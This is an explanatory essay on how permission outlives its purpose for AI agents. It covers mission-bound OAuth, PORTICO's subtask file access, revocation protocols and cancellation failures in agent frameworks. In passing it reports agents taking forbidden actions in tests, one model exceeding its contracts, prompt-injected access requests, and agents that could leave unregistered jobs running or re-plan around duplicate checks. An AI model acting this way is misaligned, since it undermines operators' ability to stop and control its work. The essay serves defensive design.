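A task can become unnecessary while the user's role, the credentials and the parent agent all stay the same. Suppose a finance administrator asks an agent at 09:00 to pay refunds for a product recall, and the company cancels the recall at noon. The user still has the finance role, so the identity provider sends no update. The agent's tokens and any use-limited credential would still renew, and a parent agent would keep signing heartbeats. The agent could keep paying refunds that the company no longer owes.

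### What a session can detect

An agent's session is its conversation, files, credentials and remaining steps, which the program running the agent saves so that work can continue after a crash or on another machine. The program detects restarts, expired tokens and failed sub-agents because they interrupt its operation. But it may get no sign that a reviewer has narrowed the task, the budget has run out or the user has changed their mind. People usually record these changes in an email or a ticketing system, if at all.

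A session is a reasonable stand-in for a task when a person is doing the work, because people stop when they no longer want to do something. An agent keeps going even after its user no longer wants the work done. Refreshing a token at least makes the program contact the issuer from time to time, but session storage is meant to keep work going without interruption, so a more durable session also preserves work that should have ended.

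| Record | What it can settle | In the recall example, after noon |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Where the agent can pick up its work | Intact |
| Access token | Whether the credential still works | Valid |
| Access policy | Whether a finance administrator may pay refunds | Allowed |
| Approval of the task | Whether the company still wants these refunds | Withdrawn, if anyone keeps this record |

Cloudflare defines an agent as one run of one task. If the same program starts a different task, or runs again the next day on a schedule, it counts as a new agent and needs its own permissions.

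### A record of the approved task

OAuth has no record of the approved task. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, proposes adding one, called a mission. This is an individual draft standard from July, with the short title *OAuth Mission* (2026). It works as follows:

1. The agent's program sends the token issuer a structured description of the task, including its goal, the systems involved and any limits.
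2. The issuer works out which permissions the task needs.
3. A person approves them, and the issuer stores the task and its permissions as a mission. It also stores a hash of each, which would expose any later alteration.
4. Every access token for the work carries the mission's ID and the hash of its permissions.
5. The issuer creates or refreshes a token only while the mission is active.

In the draft's example, an agent may read invoices from the third quarter of 2026 and write journal entries of up to $500. When it starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's token covers reading but not writing, because a permission can't pass to a sub-agent unless the mission explicitly allows it. Widening a mission requires a new approval.

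The user, the approver or an administrator can revoke a mission by its ID, without holding any of its tokens. Tokens already issued keep working until they expire, unless the service looks up their status. The sub-agent's token in the example lasts five minutes. If the refund agent's tokens lasted as long and a manager revoked its mission at noon, the refunds would stop by 12:05.

Under *OAuth Mission*, when a service looks up a token, the issuer can reply that the token is inactive because someone revoked the mission. This deliberately departs from older advice to withhold the reason, though only authorised services receive it. The service could then tell the agent to stop.

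The design still depends on somebody revoking the mission. If the manager cancels the recall by email and nobody updates the issuer, the refunds continue. The mission also specifies only the kinds of action a task needs, so an agent that reads an irrelevant invoice from the right quarter stays within its permissions. McGuinness leaves checking individual actions to a separate layer.

In one post in the series *Mission-Bound OAuth*, McGuinness argues that putting all this in the token issuer may be the wrong design, because the issuer would also have to set policy, manage each mission from start to finish and keep the records. McGuinness suggests a separate service for missions. *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), another draft, takes a similar approach. The agent proposes a mission, a Mission Authority approves it, and every later authorization depends on it.

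### A second file for one subtask

A mission can last all day, but the agent may need some of its access for only ten minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the same idea to subtasks. "Lingering authority" is temporary access that remains after the subtask that justified it has ended. To remove it, Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO, software that sits between a coding agent's model and its tools.

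In the main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout parameter to a program. The change starts in `src/api.py` and extends into `src/serialization.py`.

| What happens | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|
| The task starts | Gives access to `src/api.py`, its test file and the command that runs the test |
| The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md` | Refuses, because the task never needs this file |
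| The agent requests access to `src/serialization.py` | Grants it from the next step |
| The agent reads and edits the second file | Allows both |
| The tests pass | Withdraws access to the second file |
| The agent tries the second file again with its old handle | Refuses |

PORTICO issues a handle with each grant, valid for one task, one file, one kind of operation and one grant period. After the subtask closes, the agent still has the file's name in its context, but it can't use the file by name alone because the tools accept only a valid handle. The text it read from the file also stays in its context, as the payroll data did in the earlier timeline.

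#### Who sets the boundary

Someone writes a contract before the task begins. It lists the files the agent starts with, the extra access it may request, the events that end that access, and anything it may never touch. The model can request that PORTICO apply one of the contract's rules, but it can't add a rule or get an exception by explaining why it needs one.

PORTICO also ignores what the model writes about its own progress, such as "subgoal complete". Access ends when a test that PORTICO launched passes, when the workflow software moves to another phase, or when an authenticated person withdraws it. It reopens only after a new trusted event, such as human approval or the start of another phase.

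Without this restriction, the explanation used to get access to a file could come from a malicious comment in the source code, or from a model that is mistaken about which files its task needs.

PORTICO handled one request at a time in the tests. If an agent ran several calls in parallel, PORTICO would have to check each handle again immediately before the action.

### What PORTICO prevented and what it cost

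Santos-Grueiro ran most of the tests with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight coding model, on three sets of artificial projects. Set A had 17 scenarios with forbidden files or actions within easy reach. Set B had 37 coding tasks, many of which needed extra access partway through. Set C had 14 legitimate tasks surrounded by hostile or misleading text. Each case ran five times under each condition.

Three of the conditions represent common practice: full access, a fixed list of allowed tools and files, and a sandbox that confines the agent to its workspace. The other two use PORTICO, which allows only the starting permissions in one and also grants and withdraws temporary access in the other.

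| Result | Full access | Fixed list | Sandbox | PORTICO, starting access only | PORTICO with temporary access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, forbidden actions (rate) | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Set B, tasks completed | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |
| Set B, runs within the contract | 92% | 92% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Set C, tasks completed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Set C, forbidden actions (rate) | 31% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

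The same contract determined what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted, so the zeros confirm only that PORTICO enforced its contracts. The completion rates are more informative. With only the starting files, the agent finished about a fifth of the tasks in set B, and temporary access raised that to 87%.

#### Stale uses

Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of withdrawing access, so Santos-Grueiro also used a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never took them back. In the first test below, both versions completed all ten runs and made the same decisions until the subtask closed.

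| Attempt after the subtask closed | Succeeded when access stayed open | Succeeded with PORTICO |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file again | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Writing to a file, from a fixed script | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Changing files or Git data or contacting a network host, from a scripted agent | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| The same kinds of action, attempted by Qwen3-Coder | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

A separate answer file, which PORTICO never read, determined which later actions counted as forbidden. But the tests deliberately prompted each stale use, so although they show that an old handle stops working, they don't measure how often an agent would reuse one unprompted.

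PORTICO also hides closed permissions from the model, on the theory that a model won't plan around an option it can't see. The evidence for this is mixed. In one group of 20 runs, the agent made 67 forbidden requests with the options hidden and 84 with them visible. In another group of tasks, it made 48 with them hidden and 39 with them visible. PORTICO's rules blocked all of these requests, so refusing a forbidden request when the agent makes it probably matters much more than hiding the option.

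#### Unfinished work

In set B, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO, compared with 180 under the fixed list. Santos-Grueiro classifies 80 shortfalls, which must include runs beyond the 24 that the agent failed to complete with PORTICO in set B. In 30, PORTICO blocked harmless actions near suspicious content. In 20, the temporary access was too narrow. Another 15 involved something the agent had no way to request, and in the remaining 15 the model behaved erratically.

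PORTICO compared less favourably in a test on real software, which used 14 tasks in eight Python projects, including Flask and Requests. Qwen3-Coder completed all 14 under every condition and took no forbidden actions even with full access, so PORTICO worked on real code but had nothing to prevent. In further runs with several model set-ups, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and set-up, while a version that never withdrew access completed all 42. The 11 failures occurred when a contract closed access too early, offered no way to reopen it, or relied on the model to request access again and the model failed to do so.

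Stronger models may lose less when access is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro gave three tasks each to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 and Claude completed all three with PORTICO. Gemini completed only one, but it did no better when access stayed open, so withdrawal didn't cause its failures. With full access, GPT-5.5 acted outside two of its three contracts. Three tasks per model are too few to estimate a rate.

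Contracts take work to write and review, though Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long. Eight templates covered the 70 cases in a separate audit, which suggests that a team needn't write every contract from scratch. When a contract was deliberately written to allow the wrong file, PORTICO allowed it too.

### An agent that has changed since its approval

Permission can also go stale because the agent has changed since the user evaluated and approved it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that a user authorizes to diagnose a failing test. The user's role stays the same, but the agent later saves some untrusted tool output as a rule for future work, replaces its local test routine with one that uses the network, and hands the next phase to a sub-agent that releases software.

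Their proposal fixes two boundaries when the user gives permission. One is a ceiling *B*, the set of all effects the agent may ever have under this permission. The other is a list of the kinds of change the permission can survive. Below the ceiling, the agent's active permissions *P* can shrink at any time. They can grow only if specified evidence supports the increase, and the system always removes anything outside *B*:

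*P* = (proposed permissions) ∩ *B*

Before each action, software outside the agent's control checks that every change so far was of an approved kind and that the requested effects fall within *P*. If the request describes the action's real effects completely, then

real effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

and no new skill or tool can take the agent past the ceiling. A sub-agent's permissions must also fit within its parent's.

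The first of those steps is the fragile one. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which an agent's program loads a new network tool without notifying the checking software. The agent then asks to run a local test, which the ceiling allows, but the test now sends its output to an outside server. The check works correctly but uses an outdated description of the agent, so the agent can repeat the leak any number of times.

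The system handles the two boundaries differently. If an agent asks for more than the ceiling allows, the system cuts the request down. If the agent changes in a way the user didn't approve, such as switching to another company's model, the system suspends the permission even when the agent's possible actions are the same.

#### Six classes of change

| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
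| Control state | A different model, or new instructions, skills or long-term memory | Reassess the agent, and continue only if the user approved this kind of change |
| Capability | A new tool, credential or network connection | Recalculate permissions, then narrow them or ask for approval |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent | Give it less than its parent has, tied to its subtask |
| Task or phase | Moving from drafting a message to sending it | Use separate permissions for each phase |
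| Trust context | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | Track where it came from, and review it before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | A weaker sandbox, approval rule or log | Refuse to continue without an update from outside the agent |

The classes overlap. For example, saving a web page to memory changes both the agent's instructions and their source. The task or phase class is the easiest to overlook because nothing in the agent has to change. An agent that finishes testing and starts publishing keeps the same model, tools and memory, but its next mistake could reach customers.

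Simpler rules for detecting change do worse. If any altered byte cancels a permission, the agent needs a new approval every time it saves a note. A rule that checks only for changes to the agent's list of tools misses new memories and new phases.

#### Earned trust

Companies often give an agent more freedom after it has performed well. Zhang and Zhang accept this below the ceiling on the agent's permissions but object to letting performance raise that ceiling. Evidence such as passing tests and low error rates usually comes from the same session that would gain the extra permissions, so a compromised agent could produce it. If the agent can generate all the evidence it needs, the only firm guarantee is that its permissions won't exceed the highest level that evidence can unlock. A stricter guarantee requires something the agent can't supply, such as a manager's signature or an independent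 evaluation.

Permissions also tend to accumulate, because evidence from early in a session still counts later. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing access that the agent hasn't used for a certain number of steps. This limits the accidental damage an honest agent can do, though an attacker could earn the access back.

The proposal is a formal model without measurements, so its practical overhead is unknown. It also covers only changes to the agent and its task. After the 11:00 transfer in the earlier timeline, the ceiling would still allow finance operations until someone revoked the permission, so a company would also need to check the user's current role.

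### Tasks with unclear edges

Tying permission to a task works only if someone can define the task. McGuinness's post *The Mission Shaping Problem* gives the example of a chief financial officer who asks an agent to assemble the papers for a board meeting, reconcile the final numbers, and get approval before releasing the presentation. Software has to turn that request into a list of systems and operations, but "final numbers" may mean different things in two finance systems.

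According to a later post, *Mission Shaping Is Not Enough*, a boundary that is too tight leads to constant requests for predictable extra access. Operators respond by broadening the template for that kind of task until it restricts almost nothing. The post compares this to Internet Explorer's list of trusted sites, to which companies added every application that didn't work under the stricter settings.

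The post recommends approving predictable additions in advance and retiring templates that have grown too broad. PORTICO's rules for temporary access are additions of this kind, and the rise in completed tasks from 21% to 87% suggests they can remove most of the friction. But Santos-Grueiro wrote those rules for tasks with known solutions. For a request such as "research vendors and contact the promising ones", the resources needed can't all be listed at the start. *Mission Shaping Is Not Enough* recommends relying more on sandboxes, short-lived credentials and human approval before anything irreversible for such work. That seems right, although it means task-based permission is weakest for the open-ended work people most want to delegate.

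Well-chosen limits on an agent's permissions also can't guarantee that it does only what its user wanted. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do.

### Users who approve everything

If permission ends with every subtask, someone may have to renew it dozens of times a day. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Their repeated approvals may therefore reflect tiredness more than trust, so software that learns from them could wrongly treat them as evidence of trust.

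*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that they tended either to ask constantly or to let another model decide, with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve these actions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automatic review systems missed some actions that went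 beyond deliberately ambiguous instructions.

Most renewals don't need a person, because people have to decide only when the task itself changes. Under McGuinness's draft, the user approves a task once, and each token refresh checks in the background whether that approval still stands, so even very short-lived tokens cause no extra prompts. In PORTICO, a passing test can close access and a new workflow phase can reopen it.

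For those decisions, a better prompt can let one answer cover more actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which lets a user approve a range of similar actions. If a user allows searches within `/project/sales/`, later searches there need no prompt, but a search of the whole home directory triggers a new one. A user can also set firm rules that later approvals can't override, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients.

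In a benchmark of 984 recorded tasks, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless actions without asking and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded what the user had approved. It did slightly worse on 50 real sessions, where it caught 278 of 291 such actions (95.5%). In a study with 16 people, 15 preferred ConLeash to the usual prompts. Participants also chose "Always Allow" 3.5 times as often when it applied to a limited range of actions as when it covered a whole tool.

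That last result is mixed for stale permission. The approvals are narrower, but people give more lasting ones, and even a narrow approval can outlive the reason for it. Combining the two designs would help, because ConLeash's ranges would limit what an approval covers and an event such as the passing test in PORTICO would end it. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents let users change their permissions later, but few of the 21 research proposals they reviewed do.

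### Users who are away

When an agent works overnight, its permission can expire while nobody is awake to renew it. *Client Context and ID-JAG for Mission-Bound OAuth*, another of McGuinness's posts, points out that users can read and confirm what they are approving when they sign in and start a task, but not again until they return. Approving a longer period in advance avoids the interruption but recreates the original problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the same authorization may not carry the same weight a day later, even for what looks like an identical task.

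One answer is to let someone other than the user give approval. McGuinness's draft allows this, so a company could name a colleague on the night shift. It also records a single accountable approver for each mission, which at least makes clear who agreed to the extra hours.

For scheduled work with no user, such as a nightly reconciliation of accounts, *Mission Shaping Is Not Enough* accepts three sources of permission, from strongest to weakest: a template that a person has already approved for this kind of task, a formal company policy, and a signed delegation from the owner of the service. The system has to verify the source without relying on the agent's output. A model's guess about what the company would want doesn't qualify, and neither does a general permission granted before the task existed.

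If none of these applies, the agent should pause. Stopping at 02:00 and waiting until 08:00 delays the work by six hours, which is usually acceptable for a payment run but annoying for a draft report. A company could reasonably let the agent finish the report under an approval that is a few hours old, since someone can discard the draft in the morning.

Whoever approves restarting a paused task should also see which steps the agent has already completed, and any limit on spending or actions should still count what it used before it stopped. If the refund agent had paid 60 of 100 customers before the pause, a manager who saw only the original request might approve all 100 again.

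## Stopping work that is already under way

Pausing an agent prevents new requests, but requests it has already sent can still take effect. A payment may be waiting in a bank's queue, or a scheduled job may be due to run at midnight. Such work can often finish without the agent, its program or the credential used to start it.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an agent's work can continue after an operator appears to have stopped it. While working on a task, an agent makes a reservation with an outside provider and puts a message in a durable queue, which keeps each message until a program called a worker processes it. The operator cancels the task and gets a successful response, revokes the token that started the work, and sees that the local process has exited. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still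 pick it up and turn the reservation into a completed action.

Suppose that at 14:50 the agent reserves 200 laptops with a supplier and queues a job to confirm the order at 16:00. At 15:00 the company disables the user's account, as in the earlier timeline, and shuts down the agent. At 16:00 the worker that runs the job confirms the order using its own credential, so the company buys the laptops after it has withdrawn the authority to order them.

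### Cancelling a task

The Model Context Protocol handles cancellation differently for ordinary requests and long-running tasks. Its *Cancellation* (2026) covers ordinary requests. A server should stop working on a cancelled request, but it may ignore the cancellation if the work is finished or can't be cancelled. The agent's program should ignore any response that arrives after it cancels, so if the supplier's server confirms the order anyway, the program should discard the confirmation.

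Closing the connection that carries the response to an HTTP request counts as cancelling the request. A network fault could therefore cancel work that nobody meant to stop.

Long-running tool calls can use the Tasks extension, which Nwodo and Garg trace to the November 2025 version of the protocol. The server returns a task ID, which the program uses to check progress. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation but doesn't require it to stop the work. The task may still be listed as "working" afterwards, and it may end as "completed". The program may also delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. An operator who needs to know whether the laptops were ordered should keep the task ID and keep checking.

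The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard that lets one agent give tasks to another, offers a similarly weak guarantee. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing failures among groups of agents, quotes the A2A rule that the receiving agent attempts the cancellation "but success is not guaranteed". A2A also has no command to cancel all tasks at once, so an operator has to list them and cancel each one. According to pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation for a software library that uses A2A, a cancellation might fail because the task is already complete or doesn't support cancellation.

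Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for the cancellation command, advises developers to expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it, if the agent supports cancellation. A lack of updates is poor evidence that the work has stopped, because an operator would also receive none if the task continued without reporting.

These rules are weak because a server can't promise to stop an email it has already sent. Zhu and Wang accept that cancellation between services has to be cooperative, but they object to treating the acknowledgement as proof that the work has stopped.

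### Cancelled runs that finish anyway

Cancellation can also fail inside the agent's own program. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks, using small workflows that ran without a language model. In each workflow, a tool wrote to a log when its action took effect. Khan cancelled the run or let a deadline pass, then checked whether the log entry appeared after the framework had reported the stop.

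| Framework | After a cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | A tool on a separate thread finishes; an asynchronous tool stops | The action still happens |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | A tool on a separate thread finishes | The action does not happen |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | A tool on a separate thread finishes; an asynchronous tool stops | The action still happens |
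| OpenAI Agents SDK | A tool on a separate thread finishes; an asynchronous tool stops | An asynchronous tool stops; the SDK refuses to set a timeout on other tools |
| CrewAI | A tool on a separate thread finishes | The program waits past the deadline, and the action happens before the error appears |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Even an asynchronous tool finishes | The action still happens |

The main program usually can't interrupt a tool running on a separate thread. An asynchronous tool in Python regularly hands back control while it waits, and the framework can stop it then. In JavaScript, the same kind of tool kept running. An operator who clicks "cancel" can't see which kind of tool is running. OpenAI's refusal to set a timeout it can't enforce seems the best of these behaviours, because the developer discovers the problem while building the agent.

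Khan estimates that a failed cancellation or timeout lets through only one action, the one already in progress, but that action could be a large payment.

Khan ran the same tests on the workflow software Temporal. A job that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and did not carry out its action. An otherwise identical job that sent no reports completed its action after the caller had been told of the cancellation. Temporal delivers cancellations only through these reports, so a developer who leaves them out cannot stop the job.

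### Exit, revocation and an empty queue

The other signs in Zhu and Wang's example are no more conclusive. When the agent's process exits, the queue, the worker and the supplier's system are still running on other machines.

Services stop accepting a revoked token once they receive the revocation. But the queue checked the token when it accepted the job at 14:50, and the token is not checked again at 16:00. The agent may also have used the token to obtain other credentials, including those of its sub-agents, which can remain valid after the token is revoked.

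An empty queue is convincing evidence that one provider has no work left, but work may still be in transit to another. Suppose the company's purchasing service sends the confirmation at 15:00:04 and reports at 15:00:05 that it has nothing left to do. The supplier also reports an empty queue at 15:00:05, because the confirmation doesn't arrive until 15:00:06. The order still goes through after it arrives, even though both reports were true.

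Shutting down every program that worked for the agent would stop this order, but it could also stop other people's work. The worker may be processing jobs for the whole company, most of which are still authorized.

### How the protocol stops one authority

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that withdraws one source of authority, which they call a root, and then determines whether anything can still happen under it. In the laptop example, the root is the permission the user gave the agent. A central record gives each root a version number, and every task, credential, queued message and reservation carries the version that authorized it.

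1. **Retire the authority.** The central record marks version 7 as retired and moves to version 8 in one indivisible step. From then on, nobody can use version 7 to issue a credential or delegate work. The same step fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under version 7.
2. **Find what depends on it.** The system identifies every piece of work that is running under version 7, including timers and reservations that have no running process.
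3. **Refuse new actions.** Each provider installs a fence, a lasting rule that makes it reject any new action under version 7.
4. **Account for messages.** For every message on the list, a service must show that it accepted the message, refused it or let it expire. An accepted message becomes work at its destination, which that service then has to account for too.
5. **Combine the reports.** Each provider signs a report on its own work, and a verifier combines them into one verdict.

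The first step alone doesn't stop the laptops, because the confirmation is already in the queue and needs no new permission. Suppose the central record retires the authority at 15:00:00 and the supplier installs its fence at 15:00:20. A confirmation that arrives at 15:00:10 succeeds, and the supplier has to issue a receipt for it, but one that arrives at 15:00:30 fails.

The supplier uses the order of entries in its own log to decide whether the fence or the confirmation came first, so its clock doesn't have to match anyone else's. But the revocation window lasts until the slowest provider installs its fence, and the protocol sets no limit on how long that takes. If a fault cuts the supplier off from the company for two hours while the supplier's ordering system keeps working, the supplier could accept the confirmation at any time during those two hours.

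In step 4, each message needs its own ID because totals can match despite mistakes. If the company sends messages M1 and M2, and the supplier accounts for M2 twice, both sides count two messages even though M1 is missing, and M1 might be the one that confirms the order.

The verdict has three possible values:

| Verdict | Evidence | Laptop example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Every listed provider refuses the old authority, and the reports account for all work and messages | The supplier has its fence, and the confirmation was refused |
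| Not stopped | At least one piece of work can still act, or an action got through without a valid explanation | The confirmation is still waiting in the queue |
| Unknown | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | The supplier doesn't respond |

A known problem takes precedence over missing evidence, so if one job is still waiting, the verdict is "not stopped" even if another provider has not responded. An "unknown" verdict does not become "stopped" just because more time has passed.

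A verdict of "stopped" does not mean that every program is idle, that the agent finished its task or that anyone reversed what it did. If the supplier accepted the confirmation at 15:00:10 and issued a proper receipt, the verdict can be "stopped" even though the company owns 200 unwanted laptops. An operator should therefore read the receipts as well as the verdict.

### A worker with two authorities

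The worker in Zhu and Wang's example has a second valid source of authority. Suppose the head of IT had separately approved the same laptop order. The order was running under the agent's authority, but the head of IT's approval alone would have been enough.

Deleting the worker at 15:00 would stop a purchase that the company still allows. Leaving it alone would be wrong too, because the order would continue under the retired authority while everyone assumed that the other approval covered it. The protocol therefore lets the order continue only after an explicit switch, which has to meet several conditions:

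- The second authority is current and sufficient on its own.
- The system makes a fresh decision to authorize the work under it.
- The remaining work stays exactly the same, so an order for 200 laptops can't become one for 250.
- The switch happens in one indivisible step and produces a receipt that nobody can use again.

Any smaller jobs that the order has started don't switch automatically. Each needs its own receipt unless the same step explicitly covers it.

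If company policy had required both approvals, the order would have to stop when one was retired, because it would no longer have enough authority. An access list with only two names beside the order would not show whether it needed both approvals or just one. Similarly, the lists in ResidualAuth's opening example did not show which grants were independent.

It seems wise to ask before switching an expensive order to the second approval, even when that approval is technically valid. The head of IT may have approved the laptops for a project that the departing user was going to run.

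### Seventeen tests without a real provider

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the protocol and tested it in 17 cases. In the central comparison, a separate worker process scheduled an action. The test software then cancelled the work, waited for the worker to acknowledge the cancellation, and let it attempt the action anyway. The runs differed in whether the system had also retired the authority and installed a fence. Two more runs tested whether the fence survived a restart and whether it worked against a process that had opened the central record before the change.

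| What the system had done | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the work and retired the authority | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the work, retired the authority and installed a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
| Retired the authority, installed a fence and restarted | 1 | Rejected |
| Retired the authority and installed a fence while another process held an older record | 1 | Rejected |

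In the first three rows, the worker had scheduled the same action before anyone intervened, so the fence explains the different result. Retiring the authority in the central record was not enough to stop the action.

The other ten cases covered the rest of the design. In one, work switched correctly to a second authority. Two cases with missing evidence ended as "unknown", and two with work still running or an undelivered message ended as "not stopped". Another accounted for two actions that a provider had accepted before its fence was in place. The remaining four tested repeated requests and invalid ones, such as an attempt to use one approval where the work needed two.

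All 17 cases had the expected outcome. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 corrupted test records. Zhu and Wang had altered these records and then recalculated their digital fingerprints, so a simple tamper check would have passed them. The checker had to detect events that made no sense, such as a message that appeared to have been sent after the authority behind it was retired.

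These results show that the software follows its design, including after a crash. They are weaker evidence about a company's systems, because no real provider took part. The tests made no network requests or payments, and the "actions" were entries in a local record. Some cases had labels borrowed from real protocols, but Zhu and Wang say those protocols weren't tested. How long a shutdown would take across ten actual suppliers is still unknown.

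### A complete inventory

Zhu and Wang also prove that a "stopped" verdict is never wrong if their assumptions hold. They assume that every protected action passes through a check that can enforce the fence, that providers keep complete and honest records, that messages have unique IDs, and that the central record survives crashes. Their most important assumption is that the company has an inventory of every service, queue and provider through which the old authority could act.

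If the inventory includes a supplier that can't report its pending work, the system handles the gap safely by giving the verdict "unknown". But nobody asks for a report from a supplier that is missing from the inventory, so the verdict can be "stopped" while an order is still waiting there.

This assumption is hard to meet when an agent can run commands. The agent could create a scheduled job on a machine that nobody has registered, perhaps as a sensible way to finish its task overnight. Even skilled investigators miss connections, as in the Salesloft breach, where they confirmed the theft of Drift's email tokens only after the first revocation.

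No cleverer verifier could remove the need for the providers' help. Zhu and Wang show this by comparing two situations:

1. In one, an uncooperative supplier has no pending work. In the other, it has one delayed order that will go through at 16:00.
2. The supplier neither lists its pending work nor offers a way to block it, so the company sees exactly the same evidence in both situations.
3. A verifier that answers "stopped" is wrong in the second situation. One that never answers "stopped" misses a genuine shutdown in the first.

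"Unknown" is the only safe answer based on that evidence. Companies that adopted the protocol today would probably get that answer often, since cancellation in MCP and A2A provides little more than an acknowledgement. A company could install the fence in its own gateway in front of a supplier, but the gateway could only block requests that hadn't yet passed through it.

The proofs also don't guarantee that a shutdown will ever reach a verdict of "stopped". If a provider stays unreachable, the shutdown remains unresolved, and someone has to decide how to contain any effects that might still occur.

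### What revocation can do at each stage

Zhou and Zhang argue that what revocation means should depend on how far an operation has progressed. The table applies their distinctions to an agent that buys goods and shares information.

| Stage | What revoking access can do | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't sent the request | Block it | A service that has received the revocation |
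| The agent has read some data | Block further reads | Separate controls on using and sharing what it read |
| The agent has submitted a request | Nothing on its own | Cooperation from the service carrying it out |
| The request timed out and its outcome is unknown | Block a retry | An answer from the service about the original request |
| The purchase is complete | Nothing | A compensating action, such as a refund |
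| A recipient has the information | Nothing | No access control can recall it |

Revocation is most awkward to handle when the outcome of a request is unknown. Suppose an agent is allowed to buy one item, its request times out, and the company then revokes its permission. The revocation prevents a second attempt, but the company still doesn't know whether the first one succeeded. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the request, the permission behind it and that the outcome is unknown. Until the service responds, the company should treat the item as possibly bought.

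That caution causes problems when several agents share a limit. If the company releases the unused allowance too early, another agent may buy a second item. If it holds the allowance indefinitely, one lost reply can block useful work for days. The company can avoid both problems when the service reports whether a request succeeded. Some services only recognize repeated requests, which makes an authorized retry safe but doesn't show whether the first attempt worked.

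An agent may also respond to a timeout by making a new plan instead of repeating the request. It could split the order for 200 laptops into two orders of 100, or try another supplier. The new orders wouldn't match the original, so the suppliers' duplicate checks wouldn't catch them.

### Stop, finish or undo

Once a company has found the unfinished work, the best way to handle it depends largely on the state the work is in partway through.

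Stopping works well when each item is complete in itself. The refund agent that had paid 60 of 100 customers can stop after the sixtieth without leaving anyone partly paid. The company needs a reliable list of the 60, but it can deal with the other 40 later.

Finishing a task is better than stopping when the halfway state is worse than both the state before it began and the state after it is done. Examples are a transfer where money has left one account but hasn't reached another, and a database that an agent has half converted to a new format. But the inconvenience of stopping doesn't justify continuing under the old authority. Someone with current authority should approve the remaining steps, and Zhu and Wang's explicit switch is a good way to record that approval.

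Service designers should make part of this decision before any agent uses the service. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, each provider defines the point after which an action needs no further authorization. If the laptop supplier puts that point at the reservation, the later confirmation only completes an accepted order, and the fence won't stop it. If the supplier puts it at the confirmation, the company can still withdraw at 15:59. The later point seems better for expensive purchases, but for a bank transfer it may be safer to let an accepted payment settle.

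Undoing the work is a new action, so it needs its own authority. The stopped agent shouldn't have that authority and may no longer have a working credential. Zhu and Wang therefore treat reversal as a separate, authorized process. Their paper and Zhou and Zhang's both draw on sagas, a method that the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. In a saga, an application handles a long transaction with explicit compensating actions. Returning the laptops would be one such action, though the supplier might charge a fee. The company should first find out whether the order went through. No comparable action exists for a confidential report that has reached the wrong person.

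Other work may already depend on the result. The laptop order might have led one agent to book a delivery and another to update the budget. *Airlock* reviewed the stop controls in agent frameworks and found none that identifies who has used a bad output. Some frameworks can restore an earlier saved state, but this resets the agent's records and doesn't cancel the delivery. CrewAI's replay function reruns every later task, which could place the order a second time.

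How a company should stop an agent's work also depends on why it revoked the permissions. When an employee changes teams, most of their agent's unfinished work is probably legitimate, and a colleague can take it over. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, finishing its work could carry out the attacker's plan. The company should then stop everything it can, even if this causes some disruption, and check each queued job before allowing it to continue.

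Zhou and Zhang suggest basing recovery rules on whether each service can cancel a submitted request, prevent duplicates or report an outcome. A developer could record which of these each tool supports before giving it to an agent. If a service supports none of them, a person should approve each irreversible request before the agent sends it, because the company may have no way to stop the request or learn its outcome.
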